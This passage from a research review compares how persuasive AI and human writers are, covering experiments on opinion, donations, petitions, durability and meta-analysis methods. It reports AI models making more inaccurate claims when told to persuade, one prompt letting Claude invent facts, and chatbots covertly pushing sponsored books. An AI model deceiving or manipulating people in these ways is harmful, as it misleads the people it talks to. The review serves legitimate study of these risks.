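| Picking the best of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the separate model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The paper's headline figure, a 51% increase in persuasiveness from training for persuasion, is the largest gain it found. The average gain for the two open models in the table was about 32%. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the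 most persuasive conversations made no detectable difference.

Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained a model after its initial training mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised persuasiveness by 27%, more than any of the other seven strategies. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The researchers point out that people might use these techniques better than an LLM does.

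Personal data helped very little, adding no more than one point however it was used. This makes it less likely that knowing its opponents' age or politics explains much of GPT-4's success in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues. Such targeting works only if different groups respond differently to the same argument, and Salvi and colleagues note that other researchers dispute that they do. An AI in conversation can also learn what someone cares about from their replies, which leaves less for a personal profile to add.

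Conversation had a larger advantage over a fixed message. The reported gain was 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 points on a base of 6.1 would be 48%. This may also be partly an effect of quantity, because the conversations averaged seven turns and people who chatted with the AI probably read far more than 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from either conversation or personal tailoring over a single generic message. But the AI in that study moved opinions by only about 2.5 to 4 points, and a 50% improvement on an effect that small is easy to miss without a very large sample.

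### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The *Science* team used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of messages, and the two sets of counts correlated at 0.87. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use evidence raised the number of claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change.

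The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained for general use. Because the researchers assigned the strategies at random, there is strong evidence that the information strategy persuades better. The evidence that the number of claims is the reason is weaker, since a model told to use evidence may also reason more carefully or stay closer to the subject.

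Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to persuade most, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

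These figures don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that a model making more claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. When the *Science* team told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade better. In Anthropic's experiment with amateur writers, the prompt that allowed Claude to invent facts produced the most persuasive arguments.

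Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.70 in the *Science* study, and says the most obvious explanation is that the model is newer. But the 0.70 is an average over every strategy and model in that study, including some very small models, so the increase could be much smaller if similar models and strategies were compared.

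### An AI held to human length and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment with debaters bears most directly on the claim that AI text is more persuasive than human text. They tested the usual AI, whose replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, and a limited version with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, close to the debaters' own averages.

The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring each model's overall average to the intended length. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its target became 42, which would bring the final average to 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

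The limits reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). The difference between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), so a lead of even two points for either side is unlikely.

Because assignment was random, the loss can be attributed to the limits. But the limits changed length, delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

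Hackenburg and colleagues also compared claim counts with persuasiveness across their human and AI conditions and report an R² of 0.89, meaning that claim counts predict 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness between conditions. But the calculation uses only 13 averages, one per condition. The conditions with more claims also tended to have longer messages, so word counts might predict persuasiveness about as well. Averaging also removes the differences between individuals, so the 0.89 doesn't measure how well claim counts explain why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

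The researchers also compared people with AI after adjusting for the number of claims. When they excluded the limited AI, people were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (interval 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more). This is consistent with the number of claims explaining the whole gap, but also with AI keeping a lead of up to three points for some other reason. When they included the limited AI, people were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI (interval 0.1 points less to 3.0 points more).

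The debaters' claim counts help explain that reversal. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The limited AI made about 12 and only tied with them. Increasing the AI's claims from 12 to 37 had added 4.2 points. If only the number of claims mattered, and each doubling added the same amount, the limited AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. Something else must have made up for the debaters' smaller number of facts. They may have chosen better facts or explained them better.

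### Cutting the words and cutting the facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to separating length from content. In its first experiment, GPT-4 read each American participant's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, then tried to talk them out of it. The researchers changed one feature of the AI's approach at a time.

| Version of the AI | Average fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
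| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| As short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| Told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The short version of the AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, but it was no less effective. Taking away the evidence removed about two-thirds of the effect. Telling the AI not to persuade made no detectable difference, which suggests that persuasive rhetoric contributed little to the effect.

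Each of the altered versions had only about 130 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the standard effect. But the estimate for the short version was a gain, and its interval makes a loss of more than about 1.5 points unlikely. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. That rate comes from political issues and may not apply to conspiracy theories, but the result is a reason to doubt that every extra claim adds to the effect.

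Costello and colleagues shortened the AI's text less than Hackenburg and colleagues did in the debater experiment. Their short version kept about half its words and two-thirds of its claims, with no added delay. The limited AI in the debater experiment kept about a sixth of its words per message and a third of its claims. An AI may be able to cut a lot of padding and become less persuasive only when it has to drop important facts.

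The version without evidence isn't a perfect test either, because it also contained more stories and metaphors than the standard version. If those stories put people off, the comparison exaggerates how much the facts contributed.

### Why more information might persuade

If supplying more information does make AI more persuasive, the simplest explanation is that each additional argument moves the reader slightly further, and an AI can fit more arguments into a conversation than a person can.

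It is also possible that only a few of the arguments persuade each person. Someone deciding whether the UK should raise the state pension age might care only about how it affects people in physically demanding jobs. An AI that makes 37 claims is more likely to mention this than a debater who makes five. A persuader who knew the person's main concern would need far fewer words. This would explain why the short version in the conspiracy experiment did so well, since the AI had read each person's reasons before it began.

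A long message full of figures might also persuade readers who check none of the figures, because they may assume that someone with so much evidence is probably right. In that case, irrelevant facts would work nearly as well as relevant ones. Participants' ratings can't show whether this happens. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, more than any other rating. But people who were merely impressed by the figures might also say that the arguments were strong and that they had learned a lot.

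Length and speed could also make it harder to object, because a person who receives 294 words at once can answer only one or two points. Waiting a minute and a half for 51 words gives people time to think of a reply, or to lose interest. People enjoyed talking to the limited AI 6.4 points less and felt 6.8 points less understood.

The limited AI also seemed 7.5 points more human. Since Tomaino found that people argue back more when they think they are talking to a person, this could account for some of the loss. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* casts doubt on this explanation, because its AI was no less persuasive when the researchers described it as an expert, implying that it was human.

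The debater experiment would have narrowed the possibilities if it had also tested an AI that sent long messages after a 92-second wait and one that sent short messages immediately. Researchers could test whether facts persuade mainly by making an argument seem strong by giving some readers relevant facts and others the same number of true but irrelevant ones.

### What this means for "AI text is more persuasive"

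Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the *Science* results to mean that LLMs persuade as people do, with evidence and arguments rather than special wording. The tie with the debaters supports this view, because the AI's text was no more persuasive than theirs at about the same length and speed, even though it contained more facts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that wording partly explains Claude's success in their quiz, but Claude wrote about five times as much per question as its human rivals, so it is hard to separate the effects of style and quantity.

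Length and speed probably don't explain all of the AI's lead over ordinary people. The limited AI matched the coached debaters, whose effect on opinion was about twice that of the random laypeople. That comparison is approximate because it is between separate experiments, but it suggests that AI would beat most people by several points even in short, slow messages. Knowing more relevant facts may be enough to explain that lead.

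It is also unclear whether people could match AI if they had the same information. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* and *Just the Facts* both suggest they could, but an AI supplied the arguments in both studies. A better test would be to give human debaters a searchable file of the AI's facts and let them paste from it.

In the debater experiments, the AI's lead depended on sending far more text than the debaters, far faster. For now, describing that result as "AI text is more persuasive" is misleading, because it suggests that a paragraph by an AI beats a paragraph of the same length by a skilled person. A chatbot can send that much text in a conversation, but there is no room for it in a leaflet or a 200-word post, which may be one reason why AI has done less well against skilled writers in single messages.

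## Actions taken and opinions kept months later

The opinion experiments rely on ratings people gave minutes after reading or talking. Moving a slider from 40 to 55 takes almost no effort, and nobody has to stand by the answer the next day. Charities and campaigns usually want people to act, for example by giving money, or to still hold a view months later. Far fewer studies have measured either outcome, and fewer still have compared AI with people. In the largest such comparison, an AI raised much more money than professional canvassers, but the donations came only from a £1 bonus. In the longest follow-up of opinions, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained.

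### Giving money

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had people chat by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decide how much of a £1 study bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group of 341 people chatted with an AI about something else.

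The AI increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or 21.3p per person, compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers increased them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6), 14.7 points less than the AI (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers (21.3 divided by 6.6). That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point lead, because it depends on how much the small control group happened to give. With the same lead, the AI would be 2.3 times as effective if the canvassers' true effect were 11.6 points, and nearly 11 times as effective if it were 1.5.

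The stake was also very small. AppcoUK's real donors had given an average of about £36 each, whereas these participants were dividing a pound they had just received. Someone might give away 40p of that pound and still refuse to set up a monthly payment. The canvassers again had to work in text instead of face to face, where refusing is more awkward. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, an approach that had worked in an earlier study.

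Written appeals by AI raised slightly more money than those by humans. Caffier and colleagues gave each participant ten cents to divide between themselves and six charities, each represented by one post. On average, each GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the money, compared with 12.7% for posts by students and graduates trained in behavioural science. When ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes wrote the human posts, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Both leads are worth less than a third of a cent per post. Because all six posts competed for the same ten cents, the results are better evidence of which appeals people preferred than of whether GPT-4.5 would increase total giving.

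An AI that isn't instructed to raise money may not increase donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice (*d* = 0.91), and the AI wrote about eight times as many words. But participants pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant.

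The published figures imply that the true difference between AI and human advice could be anything from about £8 less to £3 more, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If there was no difference, the likely reason is that the AI and human advisers recommended much the same thing. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people.

In a test with much more at stake, an older kind of AI did worse than people. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some borrowers with late payments to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day past the due date, the share of overdue money collected was 12 percentage points lower in the AI group. The share of borrowers who promised to repay in the first call they answered was 21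 percentage points lower with AI, and those who promised the AI were less likely to keep their word.

These callers used fixed scripts and an obviously synthetic voice, and the cases date from 2021 and 2022, so the result doesn't show how a current LLM would perform. But Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, and better writing might not change that. The Save the Children experiment was not designed to test this, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI.

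### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, who gave 17,950 responses. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, for example one to let asylum seekers work. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

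People who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation also slightly increased donations to the organisation, by 4.9 percentage points of a bonus of between 50p and £4. That is much less than the 21.3 points for Save the Children, but the conversation in this experiment was meant to get a signature, not a donation.

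The experiments show that AI can get people to sign petitions, but they included no human persuaders, so they don't show that AI does this better than people. The researchers found that the AI's effects were similar to or larger than those in published experiments on canvassing and direct messages. This comparison is rough because those experiments used different petitions, participants and settings.

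The correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, but these are too few data points to rule out a real relationship. With 15, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed fairly little in their effect on signing, which they raised by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, and this makes any relationship harder to detect.

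The effects of the instructions are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions. But they increased signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, the most successful approach let the model combine any of the other strategies, such as helping people plan when and how to act or asking them for a series of small commitments.

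Opinions and actions may respond differently because the effects come from different people. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Political scientists distinguish between persuading people and mobilising those who already agree. Someone who rates a petition 6 out of 7 has little room to become more favourable but may sign when asked, while someone who moves from 2 to 4 may still not want to sign.

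This matters for the comparison with people because the AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come largely from supplying more information. If information does little to make people act, the AI may be better than debaters at changing opinions but no better at changing actions. The donation experiment is encouraging for AI on this point, but it covers only one charity and one model.

### Choosing what to buy

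In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
| --- | --- |
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% |
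| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

A chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first did not do measurably better than the search page. The large increase came from instructing the model to sell. But the experiment had no human seller for comparison, and a good bookseller with the same instructions might also have persuaded most customers.

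A choice between free books is also easy to change. Participants next decided whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, and the rates didn't differ significantly between the five groups. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so most people can't have wanted their choice very much. Salvi and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that the chatbot created genuine conviction. The rates do suggest that people didn't value the promoted books less, but the chatbot didn't make them any keener to own a book either. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

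Studies comparing AI with human advertising have found little difference. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) had participants choose between AI-written and human-written advertisements, and the AI-written ones received 51.14% of clicks. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) ran advertisements on X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. Those made by a person working with an AI performed about as well overall as those made by two people. This second study took place under real conditions, but it tested AI assistance rather than text that an AI wrote alone.

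### What remains months later

A rating given straight after a conversation may reflect an argument that is still fresh, or a wish to please the researchers. To find out how much of the effect lasts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on opinion, 2,782 of the 4,055 persuadees rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (about ten months for most). The table gives their effects in points on the 100-point scale.

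| | Straight after | Five to ten months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

The AI's effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not. The AI's lead had shrunk by almost three-quarters.

As a ratio, though, the AI's lead grew, from 1.8 times the human effect at first to nearly five times at the follow-up (1.9 ÷ 0.4 = 4.75). Someone could therefore report that AI was almost five times as persuasive as people months later, when the difference was 1.5 points out of 100. Ratios can become very large when the denominator is close to zero. This one is also almost meaningless because the human effect could have been zero, and then the ratio would be undefined. The difference is more informative, and it is more precise than either effect alone because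 it doesn't depend on the control group.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the original questions and the preregistered statistical models, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human were about equally likely to return, and the AI's advantage remained in checks that accounted for those who did not.

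Some of the effect remained, which is evidence that people weren't only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI's effect kept about 14% of its original size, compared with 5% for human persuaders, although the 5% is very uncertain. If long, fast replies worked by leaving people no time to object, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human one, because opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster.

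Studies with shorter follow-ups have found that much more of the effect remains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the effect of a conversation on people's willingness to admit they might be wrong was as large after 14 days as immediately afterwards. Researchers who stopped measuring at two weeks could easily conclude that an effect was permanent.

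The effect of AI persuasion is not always as clear after two weeks. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) found that role-play with an LLM increased support for refugees by 9.7 points in Britain and 12.6 in Kenya immediately afterwards. A third experiment, with a two-week follow-up, found weaker effects that were not significant (*p* = 0.070). It also compared different groups of people instead of the same people before and after, so fading may not be the only reason the effects were weaker.

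These studies differ in topic, model and measure, so their figures don't form a single curve, but they suggest that the loss slows over time. If an effect shrank by the same proportion every month, 40% remaining after one month would become about 1% after five, well below the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Of the four studies with figures for how much remained, only theirs had human persuaders, so the others can't show whether AI's effects outlast those of people.

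Repeating the conversation might make an effect last longer, but there is little evidence on this yet. Velez and colleagues tested hidden arguments over eight weeks and found no sign that their effect built up, though most participants encountered few of the arguments.

About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so most of the original 14.7-point lead had gone. The charity still keeps the first donation, just as a petition keeps a signature after the signer has lost interest. Fading therefore matters less to a fundraiser who needs one donation today than to a campaign that talks to voters in spring and needs their support in autumn.

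## Why results differ: pooled estimates and their spread

When researchers pool experiments that compare how persuasive AI and people are, the average difference is close to zero, but individual results vary more than chance can explain. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the next study's result. The cause of the variation is hard to identify because the studies differ in several ways at once.

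### How pooling works

A meta-analysis converts each study's result into a common unit, such as Hedges' *g*, and takes a weighted average. If the weights depended only on the number of participants, one huge experiment on gun control could decide the answer for vaccines and propaganda too. A random-effects meta-analysis limits this by assuming that each study has its own true effect and that these true effects vary around an average. Their variance is τ² (tau squared), and each study gets this weight:

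weight = 1 ÷ (*v* + τ²)

Here *v* is the study's sampling variance, the uncertainty from having a limited number of participants. For two equal groups and a small effect, it is about 4 divided by the total number of participants.

Hölbling and colleagues used this method to pool 12 estimates from seven papers, with 17,422 participants. Their largest sample had 4,511 people and their smallest had 300. If the true effect were the same in every study, the largest sample would get about 26% of the weight and the smallest 2%. Their figures imply a τ² of about 0.01, which makes the shares roughly 12% and 6%.

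I² is the share of the variation among results that reflects real differences between studies:

I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + typical *v*)

Hölbling and colleagues found an I² of 76%. This doesn't show how much the true effects differ between studies, because I² also depends on the size of the studies. If the variance of the true effects (τ²) is 0.01, I² is 20% when every study has 100 participants and 93% when every study has 5,000.

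A prediction interval is more useful to someone planning a study or a campaign. It estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall:

prediction interval = pooled effect ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of estimates (2.23 for 12). As studies accumulate, SE shrinks and the confidence interval around the average narrows. The prediction interval stays wide if the true effects differ, because adding studies doesn't eliminate τ².

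### No average difference, but a wide range

The pooled effect was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. The average difference is therefore very small, probably less than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

Hölbling and colleagues don't report τ², but I² and the sample sizes imply a value of about 0.0098 if each study's groups were roughly equal in size. This estimate is probably close, because it reproduces their confidence interval almost exactly. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.036, so the prediction interval is 0.023 (the average before rounding) ± 2.23 × √(0.0098 + 0.036²), or −0.21 to 0.26.

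On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, this ranges from a human lead of about 5 points to an AI lead of about 6. If the true effects follow a bell curve, one side or the other leads by at least 0.1 standard deviations in about a third of settings. Among the pooled studies, GPT-4 with personal data beat human debaters who were paid a flat fee, while GPT-3's unedited articles did slightly worse than real propaganda. It is fair to say that these varied studies show no average difference, but calling AI and people equally persuasive would wrongly imply that the next comparison should also come out close to zero.

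The prediction interval is uncertain because 12 estimates from seven papers are too few to measure τ² well. It also applies only to studies like those in the pool. The search for papers ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points in conversation and elite debaters by 4.6 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, the lead over laypeople would be an effect of 0.33, which is outside the prediction interval, and the lead over debaters would be 0.18, which is inside it.

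### Small studies

An effect must be about 0.23 to be statistically significant in an experiment with 300 people, but only about 0.06 in one with 4,500. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to exaggerate effects. Egger's test checks for this by measuring whether effects vary systematically with the precision of the studies. The test was significant in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues (*p* = 0.018).

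This doesn't establish that unpublished studies are missing. The main outlier, the comparison in which GPT-4 received its opponents' personal data, had only 300 participants and showed a large AI lead. That lead could reflect the personal data, luck, or selective publication, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. A second method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many missing studies would explain a lopsided pattern, and its estimate was zero.

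The average remained non-significant whichever single study was left out. The nine estimates from peer-reviewed papers averaged 0.046, with an interval from −0.052 to 0.145. But limiting the average to peer-reviewed papers removed all three Claude estimates, so it changed the mix of models as well as the standard of review.

### Seven papers with seven combinations

Hölbling and colleagues tested three moderators (study features that might change the result): the AI model, the format and the subject. None was significant on its own. A statistical model with all three explained 82% of the variation between studies, and I² fell to 36%.

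That explanation looks weaker once one checks which papers had which features. Two of the seven papers have not been mentioned before. Chu and Liu's *Can AI tell good stories?* compared health stories by GPT-4 with human ones, and Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in political conversations. The last column shows the result of applying the published coefficients to each paper's features, with positive numbers favouring AI.

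| Paper | Model | Format | Subject | Predicted *g* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | +0.22 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Politics | −0.02 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Quiz | −0.07 |
| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 | Single message | Health | −0.05 |
| Karinshak and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Health | +0.17 |
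| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single message | Politics | −0.05 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | −0.10 |

No two papers share the same combination. The statistical model uses six numbers (five coefficients and an intercept) to describe seven papers, so it would have fitted well whatever the real reasons for the differences were.

One of its odder findings is that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, by 0.22. The entire 0.22 is the gap between the predictions for two papers, the only two that share a format and a subject but differ in which of these models they used. One compared GPT-3's vaccination appeals with the CDC's and the other compared health stories, so they differ in much more than the model.

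The estimated penalty for single messages is even less believable. On its own, format made a difference of only 0.05, but in the combined model single messages did 0.49 worse than conversations, a gap larger than the roughly 0.33 between the highest and lowest predictions in the table. The model also implies that GPT-4 would have a lead of 0.44 in conversations about health, a combination that none of the seven papers tested. In the closest test, the HPV vaccination trial by Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-4o did no better than official reading material, which doesn't support a lead that large. For the quiz, the model predicts a slight human lead, but Claude was ahead.

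Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge that the combined model may be overfitted, describing quirks of these 12 estimates rather than a general pattern. Its results also changed noticeably with the set of papers. A September 2025 version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), included eight studies, and its combined model left an I² of only 14%. The average barely differed between the two versions (0.01 compared with 0.02), so it deserves more trust than the model's explanation of the spread.

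A smaller problem is that a preprint by Hölbling and colleagues gives the number of conversational estimates as five in one place and four in another. The journal version gives five throughout, which matches its list of studies, but its results for format are identical to those in the preprint. Either the "four" was only a writing error, or the researchers corrected the number without rerunning the analysis.

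The meta-analysis did not record how strong a human comparator each study used. The human writers in these papers include government health writers, covert propagandists, amateurs competing for a prize and strangers paid a flat fee. The choice of writers can change the AI's lead by several points, so it could account for much of the variation that the meta-analysis attributes to models or subjects.

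### What went into the average, and what stayed out

The 12 estimates are based on quite different outcomes, including support for a policy, intentions, agreement with propaganda, and the share of quiz answers on which people followed the persuader. Hölbling and colleagues aimed to use the outcome in each study that was closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. For the vaccination appeals, however, they used ratings of how effective the messages seemed, although that study had also measured readers' attitudes to vaccination.

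Standardising the results doesn't make these outcomes equivalent. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, effects on opinion were a poor guide to effects on signing petitions. In a conference poster, *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) report that AI authors beat human authors on every measure when both had the same prompt, but that the advantage was smaller for attitudes and behaviour. They conclude that the quality of a message is a poor measure of how well it persuades. A meta-analysis that includes more ratings of message quality and fewer measures of attitudes might therefore find a larger AI advantage even if the technology hadn't changed.

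The search also shaped the result. Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for papers published after December 2022 with "persuasion", "persuasive", "persuade" or "persuasiveness" in the title. They found 112 different papers, read 49 in full and kept seven. They excluded 38 for their methods and four for missing statistics.

This search would miss most research on credibility and sharing, such as *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. It would also miss the experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang's meta-analysis of 30 studies on news. They found that people considered news slightly less credible when it was attributed to a machine. That finding concerns what readers think of the author more than the quality of the writing, so it belongs in a separate average anyway.

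Two large studies with relevant titles are also absent from the final seven. One compared GPT-4 with political consultants. The other, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 25,982 participants, more than the seven included papers combined. They may be missing because the review required independent groups and enough published statistics to calculate an effect size. These strict rules make the included studies easier to compare, but they also left a small and unusual sample of the research.

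### Older kinds of AI

A much larger meta-analysis reached a similar average. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human communicators. AI was less effective at changing intentions, but there were no significant differences for perceptions, attitudes or behaviour.

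Few of these experiments can have involved anything like a current LLM, because the paper appeared in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. According to a summary by City University of Hong Kong, "AI" covered four roles: holding conversations (such as chatbots and smart speakers), creating content (such as robot journalists and virtual influencers), selecting or checking content (such as recommendation systems), and making decisions (such as an "AI doctor"). Systems that recommend films or make diagnoses don't have to write arguments.

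The meta-analysis also seems to measure reactions to AI as a source more than the persuasiveness of AI-written text. AI influenced behaviour more than humans did when communication went one way, as in a newscast, but not when the audience could reply. According to the CityU summary, a machine's presence suggests accuracy and objectivity, but this impression matters less once people can interact with it. In recent LLM experiments the pattern is closer to the reverse, with AI's clearest leads over humans in conversation. LLMs have an advantage there over the scripted chatbots of 2019 because they can answer any objection.

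Huang and Wang's result is therefore useful as history and as evidence that people don't reject a message merely because it comes from a machine, but it shouldn't count as a second confirmation that LLMs and people are equally persuasive. The same applies to *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (2026), which found that prominent virtual influencers can be as effective as human ones with a similar following. An influencer's appeal depends on appearance and fame as well as on text.

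### An automated update from 2026

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update of Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis. It tests a system of LLM agents that searches for papers, extracts their statistics and pools them. Two of the system's five developers also worked on the original meta-analysis, which the team used as a benchmark. The run took about half an hour and cost $1.50.

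The system pooled 20 estimates and found an average effect of 0.143 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and an I² of 88%. The mix of studies included could explain this result without AI having become more persuasive than humans since 2025.

- The system appears to have counted the three experiments by Bai and colleagues twice, once from the journal article and once from an earlier version with another title.
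- Its question allowed comparisons with any "non-LLM or human-authored control", so it could count an AI's lead over an irrelevant text. The third experiment by Bai and colleagues had no human persuasive messages at all.
- Six more estimates come from the vaccination appeals, where the system used three outcomes from each of two experiments as if they were separate results.
- One study was about people's preferences for messages, and the researchers acknowledge that the system included it by mistake.

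The four estimates for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.173 in favour of AI, but all four seem to come from just two experiments. In one, the human messages did slightly better, and the other compared the AI messages only with a control text. The 0.173 therefore can't measure an AI advantage over human writers.

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe their average as close to the original 0.02 because the two differ by less than 0.20. That margin is too wide for this question, because a human lead of 0.17 and an AI lead of 0.21 would both count as close to 0.02 even though they would support opposite conclusions.

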